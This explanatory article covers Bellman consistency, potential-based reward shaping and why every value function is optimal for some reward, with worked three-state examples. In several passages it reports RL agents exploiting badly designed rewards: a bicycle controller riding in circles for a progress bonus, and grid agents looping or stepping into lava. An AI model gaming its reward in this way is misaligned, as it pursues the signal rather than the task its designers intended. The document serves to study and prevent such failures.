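# Potential-based reward shaping and why Bellman consistency says nothing without a fixed reward

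## What does it mean for a value function to be Bellman-consistent?

A value function assigns each situation a number, the total reward a decision-maker can expect to collect from there on. The idea comes from dynamic programming, a method for solving multi-step decision problems that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. The values of neighbouring situations constrain one another. If a move in a game earns 3 points and leads to a position worth 10, then, ignoring any discount for delay, the position before the move is worth at least 13. The Bellman equation formalises this constraint, and a value function that satisfies the equation in every situation is Bellman-consistent.

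### Rewards, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi et al., 2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function r(s, a) is the number received for taking action a in state s, though some writers let it depend on the next state as well.

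The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.5 a reward of 8 is worth 8 now, 4 after one step and 2 after two. Discounting makes early rewards preferable to late ones and keeps the total finite even when rewards continue forever. If no reward is larger than R, the discounted total can't exceed R/(1 − γ).

A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy from some starting state produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. Since chance may enter through the transitions or through the policy, the value of a state is the expected return:

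V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The function Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action set to a, regardless of π, and all later actions chosen according to π. The difference Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse it is than following π in that state.

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every discounted MDP has a policy that attains the highest possible value from all starting states at once. This policy assigns one action to each state, and no policy that randomises or takes the whole history into account does better. Its values are the optimal values V* and Q*. The value V*(s) equals the largest Q*(s, a) available in s, so under optimal play no action has a positive advantage and the best actions have an advantage of zero.

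### A three-state example

An agent moves among three states, A, B and G, with discount factor γ = 0.5. From A it can stay or go to B. From B it can go back to A or go to G. G is absorbing, so once the agent enters G, it stays there and receives no further reward. Moving from B to G gives a reward of 8, and every other move gives 0.

The true values follow from the best plan. The best move from B is to enter G immediately, so V*(B) = 8. The shortest route from A to the reward passes through B, which delays the 8 by one step and halves it, so V*(A) = 4. No reward is left in G, so V*(G) = 0. This gives V* = (4, 8, 0) for the states A, B and G, in that order.

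Q* gives the value of taking an action once and acting optimally afterwards. Staying in A earns no reward and leaves the decision-maker in A, which is worth 4, so staying is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Going back from B to A also earns no reward, so it is worth 2 as well.

| Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A, go | B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, back | A | 0 | 2 | −6 |
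| B, go | G | 8 | 8 | 0 |

### The two Bellman equations

The return from any state splits into the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ].

Agarwal and colleagues call this relation, for both V and Q, the Bellman consistency equations. There is one linear equation for each state, so anyone who knows the transitions and rewards can solve for the values. Consider the policy that always stays in A but goes from B to G. Its value at A must satisfy V(A) = 0.5 × V(A), so V(A) = 0, and its value at B is 8. Its value function is (0, 8, 0).

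For optimal values, the maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

The function (0, 8, 0) fails this second equation because going from A to B is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, but the function assigns A a value of 0. It does give the correct values for a poor policy. Consistency is therefore always relative to either a stated policy or optimal choice. Here, "Bellman-consistent" refers to the optimality equation unless a policy is mentioned.

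When a candidate value function does not fit, the Bellman error measures by how much. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, define it for a fixed policy as the left side of the equation minus the right side, and the same subtraction works for the optimality equation. With a hat marking the function under test,

Bellman error at s = V̂(s) − max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ].

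The error is positive when the candidate's score for a state is higher than the value implied by the reward and the candidate's own scores for the next states, and negative when it is lower.

Now take the candidate V̂ = (10, 2, 0). It looks odd. It rates A, which is two moves from the reward, five times as high as B, which is one move away, and its score for A exceeds the only payment in the whole problem. The equation picks up the trouble at both states:

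- At A, staying offers 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and going to B offers 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The better figure is 5, the candidate has 10, and the Bellman error is 5.
- At B, going back offers 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and going to G offers 8 + 0 = 8. The better figure is 8, the candidate has 2, and the Bellman error is −6.

At G both sides are 0. We usually want to know the value error, which is the candidate minus the true value, here (6, −6, 0). Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this error is often impossible to measure because the true values are unknown. The Bellman error requires only the candidate, the rewards and the transitions, which explains much of the check's appeal.

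### Why a fixed reward allows only one consistent value function

When γ is below 1 and the reward is fixed, at most one value function can satisfy a given Bellman equation.

The proof uses the Bellman update T, which replaces each score in a value function V with the right-hand side of the optimality equation, giving a new value function TV. A value function is consistent exactly when the update leaves it unchanged (TV = V). For any two value functions V₁ and V₂, let D be the largest gap between them in any state.

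1. Fix a state and an action, and compute r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) once with V₁ and once with V₂. The reward is the same number in both and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is γ times an average of gaps between V₁ and V₂, and an average of numbers no larger than D is itself no larger than D. The two results therefore differ by at most γD.
2. Next take the maximum over actions. Suppose the maximum is higher under V₁, and let a be the action that reaches it. Under V₂ that same action scores at most γD less, and the best action under V₂ scores at least as much as a does. So the two maxima also differ by at most γD.
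3. This holds in every state, so the largest gap between TV₁ and TV₂ is at most γD.

Such an operation is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are both consistent, and let D be the gap between them. The update changes neither function, so the gap is still D afterwards. But the update also shrinks the gap to at most γD, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0, and the two functions are identical. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, gives an elementary proof along these lines for both Bellman equations. Since V* satisfies the optimality equation, there is exactly one consistent value function for each reward.

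The same inequality shows that V* can be computed by repeating the update, a procedure called value iteration. If one of the two functions is V*, each update brings the other closer to it, and after k updates the remaining distance is at most γ^k times the original, as Chen and colleagues show for Q. Starting from the odd candidate, the first update turns (10, 2, 0) into (5, 8, 0), and the second turns that into (4, 8, 0), which is V*. The largest error falls from 6 to 1 to 0, faster than the guaranteed halving.

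This argument requires a discount factor below 1. With γ = 1, the last step gives only D ≤ D, which rules out nothing, and Flemming warns that other solutions may then exist. In the three-state example, if we remove the discount and hold the end state at 0, every function (c, c, 0) with c ≥ 8 satisfies the optimality equation. A can have a score of 1,000, for instance, because staying in A leads back to a state with that score and the delay does not reduce it. With γ = 0.5, staying would support only half that score. Flemming gives a related example, an undiscounted corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for reaching the last cell. Every action in the first two cells has an optimal value of 1, so a policy that moves back and forth between them forever takes only actions with the highest value but never receives the reward.

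The solution is still unique if the maximum in the Bellman equation is replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the same contraction for this "soft" Bellman equation. The soft equation describes decision-makers who favour better actions without always choosing the best one, and it is a common model of observed human choices.

### From consistency to correctness, and the missing reward

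When the reward is fixed, a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues state that, for a given policy, the Bellman error is zero at every state and action if and only if the value error is too. For optimal values, Agarwal and colleagues prove that a function Q satisfies the optimality equation if and only if it equals Q*, and that choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state is then an optimal policy. Each equation involves only a state and the states one step away from it, yet together the equations determine values over an unlimited future. This is why consistency looks like a sign that a value function of unknown quality is correct, but the inference is secure only when the Bellman error is exactly zero everywhere, because a small Bellman error can accompany a large value error.

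The inference also depends on the reward. The reward cancels in the first step of the proof, so the contraction holds under any reward. Each reward therefore has exactly one consistent value function, but which function that is depends on the reward. If the reward for moving into G were 16 instead of 8, the optimal values would double to (8, 16, 0). The function (4, 8, 0), which is correct under the original reward, would then miss the equation at B by −8.

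Textbooks can give this dependence little attention because their problems include the reward as an input. Chen and colleagues assume for most purposes that the learner knows the reward from the start. Kang contrasts this "forward" problem with the inverse problem of finding the reward. For example, a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants to infer their preferences.

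Someone given only the scores (10, 2, 0) and a map of the permitted moves doesn't know the reward function. The errors of 5 and −6 count against those scores only if entering G gives a reward of 8 and every other move gives 0. Some other reward functions would make both errors zero. This raises the question of whether any value function can fail the consistency check when no reward function is specified.

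## Which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged?

Changing a reward usually changes which behaviour is best and which value function is consistent. One family of changes alters the values but leaves the best policies unchanged. Researchers identified it while working on reward shaping, the practice of adding smaller rewards along the way to the end of a long task. Without them, a program rewarded only at the end may practise for a very long time before it gets any feedback.

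Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the main danger of reward shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it could earn the bonus while heading towards the goal and then turn back without a penalty.

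*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a short row of states and a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1. An agent that moves back and forth for long enough therefore collects more reward than one that goes straight to the goal.

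### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a remedy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a move from s to s′, add the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward, so that the shaped reward is r′ = r + F. A move to a state with a higher potential tends to earn a bonus, and a move back tends to incur a charge. In Klassen's row, potentials that rise by 3 with each step give the same bonus of 3 for going forward, but they also charge 3 for going back. A round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

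In the three-state example, with discount γ = 0.5, the optimal values were V* = (4, 8, 0) and the best plan was to go from A to B and then to G. Suppose we use the potential Φ = (6, 2, 0), which is a poor guide because it is higher at A than at B, although B is closer to the reward.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Shaped Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
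| A, go | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| B, back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| B, go | 8 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Staying in A now gives a reward of −3 and leaving gives −5, so staying looks better if only the next reward counts. Leaving is still better over the whole future. The optimal values have changed to (−2, 6, 0), but the advantages are the same as under the original reward.

### Why the best policies survive

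Follow any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same discount and opposite signs, so these terms cancel and the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path continues forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0 and the total is −Φ(s₀).

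Shaping therefore lowers the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, whatever the agent does along the way. Averaging over paths, the value of any policy π falls by Φ(s) in state s. The ranking of policies from a given starting state can't change, and this covers poor and nearly optimal policies as well as the best ones. For the optimal values, with a prime marking the shaped problem,

V′(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

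Klassen derives the same identities from the Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q. Only one Q-function satisfies this equation for a given reward, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem.

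The potential Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so it cancels when we subtract V′ from Q′:

Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Potential shaping therefore leaves advantages unchanged, along with any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. It does change state values, shifting the optimal value function from V* to V* − Φ. Because Φ is arbitrary, the result can be any function (with proper care at end states). Optimal behaviour alone can't reveal which potential, if any, is part of the reward.

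Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the best policies, as Ng and colleagues note, because it multiplies every advantage by that constant. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping, with the same potential, c/(γ − 1), in every state.

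### Are any other additions always safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added term F that is not the shaping term of some potential, there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which adding F changes the best policies. F may still leave the best policies unchanged in a particular problem, but it is not guaranteed to do so in every problem, including ones the designer knows nothing about.

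*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the reason clearer by borrowing an idea from physics. Gravity is a conservative force, meaning that the energy needed to climb from one point to another is the same by every route. Similarly, the paper calls a reward conservative if any two endless paths from the same state have the same discounted total. Telescoping the discounted sum shows that the shaping term of a bounded potential is conservative.

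The reverse also holds. Suppose F is conservative, and let C(s) be the total that every path from s collects. A path that starts with a move to s′ collects F for that move and γC(s′) afterwards, so C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′). Setting Φ = −C and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is a shaping term.

If F is not conservative, two paths from some state have different F totals, say 1 apart. To sketch the proof, we choose dynamics that let the agent take either path, and an original reward that gives the path with the lower F total a total one half higher than the other's. Adding F then makes the other path better by one half. So an addition that leaves the best policies unchanged for every original reward must have the same total on all the paths an agent can choose between.

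In this framework, states are points on a graph, possible moves are arrows between them, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the discounted gradient of Φ along an arrow. The return of a path corresponds to a line integral. Jenner and colleagues use the name "curl" for a local test, the difference between the discounted totals of two two-step routes with the same start and end. In the table above, an agent can get from A back to A by staying twice, which gives shaping terms of −3 and 0.5 × −3, or by going to B and returning, which gives −5 and 0.5 × 1. Both routes total −4.5, so the curl is 0. A bonus of 3 for the move from A to B alone would give totals of 0 and 3, so it is not potential shaping. A curl of 0 everywhere proves that a reward is conservative only if the graph has enough such pairs of routes.

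Jenner and colleagues also use the graph to weaken the assumptions behind the converse. Ng and colleagues allowed every state to be reachable from every other in one step, but designers usually know more about the dynamics than that. For example, they may know that a robot on a grid can't teleport, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues need only a list of possible moves with what they call distinguishing actions, which means that whenever two different states can follow the same state, two different actions must be able to lead to them. Potential shaping is then still the only addition that preserves the best policies for every reward and for all dynamics compatible with the list. In the three-state example, each action has one possible result, so the list fixes the dynamics, and potential shaping is still the only addition that preserves the best policies for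 every reward.

More freedom appears when the designer knows the odds of chance events or the original reward:

- Suppose an action leads to state C or state D with equal probability. Paying 1 extra when it leads to C and charging 1 when it leads to D leaves its expected reward unchanged. No potential produces this if other actions also lead to C and earn nothing extra there. With odds of 60 to 40 the same payments would add 0.2 to the action and could change the best policy.
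- In the three-state example, subtracting 1 from the reward for staying in A only worsens an action that was already inferior. Under a different reward, one that made staying slightly better than leaving, the same subtraction would reverse the choice.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, build on this second kind of freedom. They prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless additions that no potential-based method can produce. Their method starts from an arbitrary bonus and adjusts it only where it would make an inferior action look best or a best action look inferior. This doesn't contradict the converse, because the method tailors its adjustment to one task. The ideal version uses the true optimal values, which the agent doesn't have while it is learning, so in practice the method relies on the agent's current estimates.

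### Bounded potentials and the end of an episode

The proof relies on γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinking to 0. In an endless process with γ below 1, this always happens if there are finitely many states, because the potential is then bounded. With infinitely many states it can fail. An example is an endless corridor with cells 0, 1, 2 and so on, a discount of 0.5 and the potential 2^n in cell n. Each step outward has a shaping term of 0.5 × 2^(n+1) − 2^n = 0, so walking outward forever adds nothing to the total reward. Standing still in cell 0 adds −0.5 per step, a discounted total of −1. The shaping terms therefore give walking outward an advantage over standing still, although each term has exactly the prescribed form. Jenner and colleagues require a bounded potential for this reason.

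A more common mistake is to give nonzero potential to the states where an episode ends, which can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0. After shaping, the reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the exit with no original reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

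The problem comes from the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N), where N is the number of steps in the episode. This term depends on where the episode ends, and so on what the agent did. In an endless process, the agent would remain in the first exit and lose 1,000 × (1 − γ) at every step. The discounted losses would add up to 1,000 and exactly cancel the bonus. If the episode stops on arrival, the agent avoids these losses and keeps the bonus.

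Grześ sets the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends. Setting only the last shaping reward to 0 is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the exits can differ in the same misleading way. He also applies the rule to time limits, so if training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the state reached then counts as terminal for that episode. With γ = 1, the leftover potential doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, and Klassen's version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state with a potential of 0.

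This condition also means that adding a constant to every reward is not always harmless. A constant reward corresponds to a constant potential, and in an episodic task that potential has to drop to 0 at the end. Müller and Kudenko point out that leaving out this correction can change the best policy. A penalty of 1 per step, for instance, favors policies that end the episode early, even at a bad exit.

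*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress scores as potentials and argues that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the optimal policies. The paper tests this on a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, where the best policy reaches the end in two steps and has a value of 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the theorem predicts a shaped value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The paper reports 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the calculation mistakenly kept a potential of 1 at the terminal state, where it should be 0.

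The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but their calculation does not guarantee this. If the terminal state has a potential of −2 and the other states have 0, reaching the end is worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. Moving back and forth between the first two states is worth about −0.47, so the agent would do better never to finish.

### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

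Advice often concerns actions rather than states, such as "brake here", so researchers have extended potentials to state-action pairs. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum of these terms still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. For any given policy, each Q-value falls by Φ(s, a), and the advantages change.

In the three-state example, staying in A is worth 2 and leaving is worth 4. If staying has a potential of 0 and leaving has a potential of 3, the shaped Q-values are 2 and 1, so an agent that picks the larger number now stays. To recover the original values of 2 and 4, it must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. In their review of earlier work, Forbes and colleagues note that the guarantee fails unless the potential's effect is removed from the final Q-values.

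A potential can change during training without changing the best policies, provided the agent uses the same value for a state when it arrives there and when it leaves. If Φ_t is the potential at step t, the term γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s) then telescopes in the same way. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep updating a potential throughout training, with the potential of terminal states held at 0.

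Combining the two extensions has caused an error in the literature. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, proposed turning any extra reward into a potential that depends on actions and changes during learning, and claimed the usual guarantee for it. Forbes and colleagues recount that Behboudian and others showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

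### Shaping as a different starting point

Because Q′ = Q* − Φ, shaping changes how far an agent's initial estimates are from the correct values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each experience, the method moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). The difference between the two is the error.

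Compare two learners that go through the same experiences. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives only the original rewards. Suppose that at some moment the second table still equals the first plus Φ. When the agent moves from s to s′, the errors are:

- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a);
- without shaping: r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

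These two expressions are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action and can move outside the maximum. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, so by induction the gap between them remains Φ throughout learning.

The two tables also lead to the same behaviour if the agent chooses actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state. Most common rules do this, including always choosing the action with the highest Q-value, usually choosing it but occasionally moving at random, and choosing each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value. With these rules, shaping a table of Q-values with a fixed potential has exactly the same effect as starting from different Q-values, and Wiewiora suggests that designers simply set the starting values instead.

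The equivalence has limits. A designer can't set a neural network's initial estimates one by one, as in a table, so adding a shaping reward may be much easier than changing those estimates. Wiewiora also expects shaping to remain useful in continuous state spaces, where a potential can supply information that the agent's state description leaves out. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during training, although the best policies remain unchanged.

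### How much shaping helps learning

Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can make learning them much slower, because a fixed potential works like a first guess at the Q-values. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent must find a goal, initial Q-values that are too low can make the number of search steps grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep the growth polynomial.

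Even a perfect potential can fail to help. If Φ = V*, every optimal value in the shaped problem is 0, the best action in each state has a shaped reward of 0, and in a deterministic task every worse action has a negative shaped reward. So an agent should be able to spot good moves at once. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. With initial Q-values of either 1 or −1, the agent still had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

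Starting the estimates at 1 fails because any action the agent has tried looks worse than those it has not, so it has to work through them all. Starting them at −1 fails because the first mediocre action the agent tries looks like a success, and the agent keeps repeating it. Starting at 0 worked far better, though the agent still could not tell untried actions from the best ones it had found. From their analysis, Müller and Kudenko favour starting slightly below 0. They also show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct a poor start, but this risks making all endings look too attractive or too unattractive.

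Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of potential matters for a neural network. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a barrier with a single opening. The barrier was a wall in one task and lava in the other, and entering the lava ended the episode with no reward. The grid changed after every episode, and the agent saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. It earned nothing until it reached the goal and had at most 324 steps. The researchers registered their tests in advance and made 160 training runs, 10 for each condition. All runs used PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly, and only the reward differed between conditions.

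One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another on the length of the shortest open path. As a control, the researchers tried a bonus like the one in the bicycle example, which rewarded progress toward the goal but didn't penalize moving away from it.

In the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with the straight-line potential or no shaping. The differences in area under the learning curve, which summarises performance over the whole of training, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values ranged from 0.007 to 0.0499, so the weakest result only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping. None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task. With that bonus, an agent could collect a discounted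 total of about 2 by moving between two neighbouring cells forever, roughly what it could earn by reaching the goal.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training, and the rule about terminal states helps to explain why. Both distance potentials start at −1 and are negative away from the goal, but the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, so falling into lava raises it to 0. Halfway along the route, a step into lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping terms add up to the same total over a complete episode whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training the agent responds to the next few rewards, which are higher for stepping into lava.

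A similar effect rewards standing still. With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, an agent that stays where it is gets a small positive shaping reward, up to 0.01 at the starting distance. In the wall task with the smaller view, some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this small reward was the cause and shifted the potential to make it negative. The loops persisted, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

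The experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions in three ways. At the time limit, the researchers kept the ordinary potential instead of setting it to 0, which leaves a residue with a weight of about 0.04. Their software also rescaled rewards during training. Finally, the theorem concerns policies that see the full state, and these agents saw only part of the grid, but the telescoping sum holds for every path regardless of what the agent sees. None of these departures looks large enough to make lava or endless loops optimal, and the failures arose in learning.

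Forbes and colleagues found a more general failure in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. Agents playing it often get a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, but this bonus can distract them from the game itself. Several methods convert such a bonus into a form that preserves the best policies. None did better than the unconverted bonus, and Forbes and colleagues conclude that the conversions hindered learning.

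One of these methods subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of the episode, which could make learning harder. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. The discounted total is correct, but the agent has to learn from a reward that is small on almost every step and then enormous. Forbes and colleagues' own method, which alters the bonus only where it would reverse a preference, outperformed both the conversions and the plain bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of adaptive reward methods and still lists as unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

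## Is every value function exactly right for some reward?

Every value function is exactly right for some reward, under assumptions that most textbook problems meet. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward, with the transitions and values fixed, is much easier than solving it for the values. The reward appears only once in the equation, so a single subtraction isolates it.

A Bellman consistency check is therefore vacuous if the reward isn't fixed, because every candidate value function passes it. The details depend on whether the values are for a fixed policy or an optimal one, and on whether they are assigned to states or to state-action pairs.

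### Values of a fixed policy

Take a policy π and let P be its transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that an agent following π moves from s to s′. Let V be the list of state values and r the list of average rewards that the policy earns in each state. The Bellman equation for π is V = r + γPV, which rearranges to

r = (I − γP)V,

where I is the identity matrix. Every V gives exactly one r. In the other direction, every r gives exactly one V, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has a single solution when γ is below 1.

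In the three-state example, γ is 0.5 and the odd candidate is V̂ = (10, 2, 0) for the states A, B and G. Under the policy that goes from A to B and then to G, the formula gives rewards of 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 in A, 2 in B and 0 in G. An agent that collects 9 and then 2 has a return of 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, which matches V̂ in A. Under the policy that stays in A and goes back to A from B, the same values require rewards of 5 in A and −3 in B.

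These rewards concern only the actions that the policy takes, so the others can have any reward without affecting V. The function Q^π covers every action, and the corresponding subtraction is

r(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − γE[V^π(s′)].

This mapping from Q-values to rewards is the inverse Bellman operator. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) proves that it is one-to-one for every fixed policy.

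### Optimal values with the same best policies

For a candidate value function V̂ to be optimal under some reward, no action can be worth more than the value of its state, and at least one action in each state must be worth exactly that much. Potential shaping provides such a reward. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the optimal values from V* to V* − Φ and leaves the best policies unchanged. If Φ = V* − V̂, the new optimal values are V* − (V* − V̂) = V̂, so the candidate is exactly right for the shaped reward.

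In the example, V* = (4, 8, 0), so Φ = (−6, 6, 0). The last column below is the shaped reward plus half of V̂ at the next state.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| B, back | 0 | −9 | −9 | −4 |
| B, go | 8 | −6 | 2 | 2 |

Under the new reward, the better action is worth 10 in A and 2 in B, matching the candidate's values, so the Bellman errors of 5 and −6 are now zero. "Go, go" is still the best plan. Valuing A five times as high as B looked wrong under the original reward, but it is correct when leaving A gives a reward of 9.

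A quite different reward also makes V̂ exact. It gives 5 for either action in A, −3 for either action in B, and 0 in G. Since the reward no longer depends on the action, the agent should move to the state with the highest value, which is A whether it starts in A or B. Staying in A is worth 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and going back from B is worth −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2, which both match V̂. The best plan is now "stay, back", and an agent that follows it never reaches G.

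Both rewards satisfy the same condition. V̂ is optimal whenever

r(s, a) ≤ V̂(s) − γE[V̂(s′)] for every action, with equality for at least one action in each state.

An action is optimal exactly when its reward equals the limit on the right-hand side. In the example, this limit is 5 for staying in A, 9 for leaving A, −3 for going back from B and 2 for going on to G. The shaped reward reaches the limit for the two "go" moves, and the state-only reward reaches it for "stay" and "back". A reward equal to the limit everywhere would make all four actions optimal.

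Without a reward, state values therefore put no restriction on which behaviour is best. A designer can pick any value function and, separately, any set of optimal actions with at least one in each state, then make both correct by setting the reward to the limit for those actions and below it for the rest. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this inequality to describe every change of reward that preserves a given set of optimal actions, where any function of the state can serve as the new value function.

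### What Q-values add

A candidate Q̂ has a number for every action, so it does determine a behaviour, namely the greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest number. To make Q̂ optimal, set

r(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γE[max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)].

Adding γE[max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)] to both sides gives the Bellman optimality equation, so Q̂ satisfies it at every state and action. Each reward has only one Q-function that does this, so Q̂ is optimal and so is its greedy policy. The formula also gives only one reward for each Q̂, so rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the same inversion for continuous Q-functions on compact state and action spaces, so the result also holds beyond small tabular problems.

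By the same formula, the Bellman error is the reverse-engineered reward minus the stated one. For a stated reward r, the error of Q̂ at an action is Q̂(s, a) − (r(s, a) + γE[max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)]). If the error is 3, the reward for that action would have to be 3 higher for Q̂ to satisfy the Bellman equation there. Without a stated reward, the Bellman error is undefined.

A small change in Q̂ requires only a small change in the reward. Xu shows that if two Q-functions differ by at most ε, their rewards differ by at most (1 + γ)ε. When two actions tie for best, a tiny change in the reward can therefore raise the Q-value of one and make it the only best action. A deterministic policy that chose the other action then has to switch actions to stay optimal.

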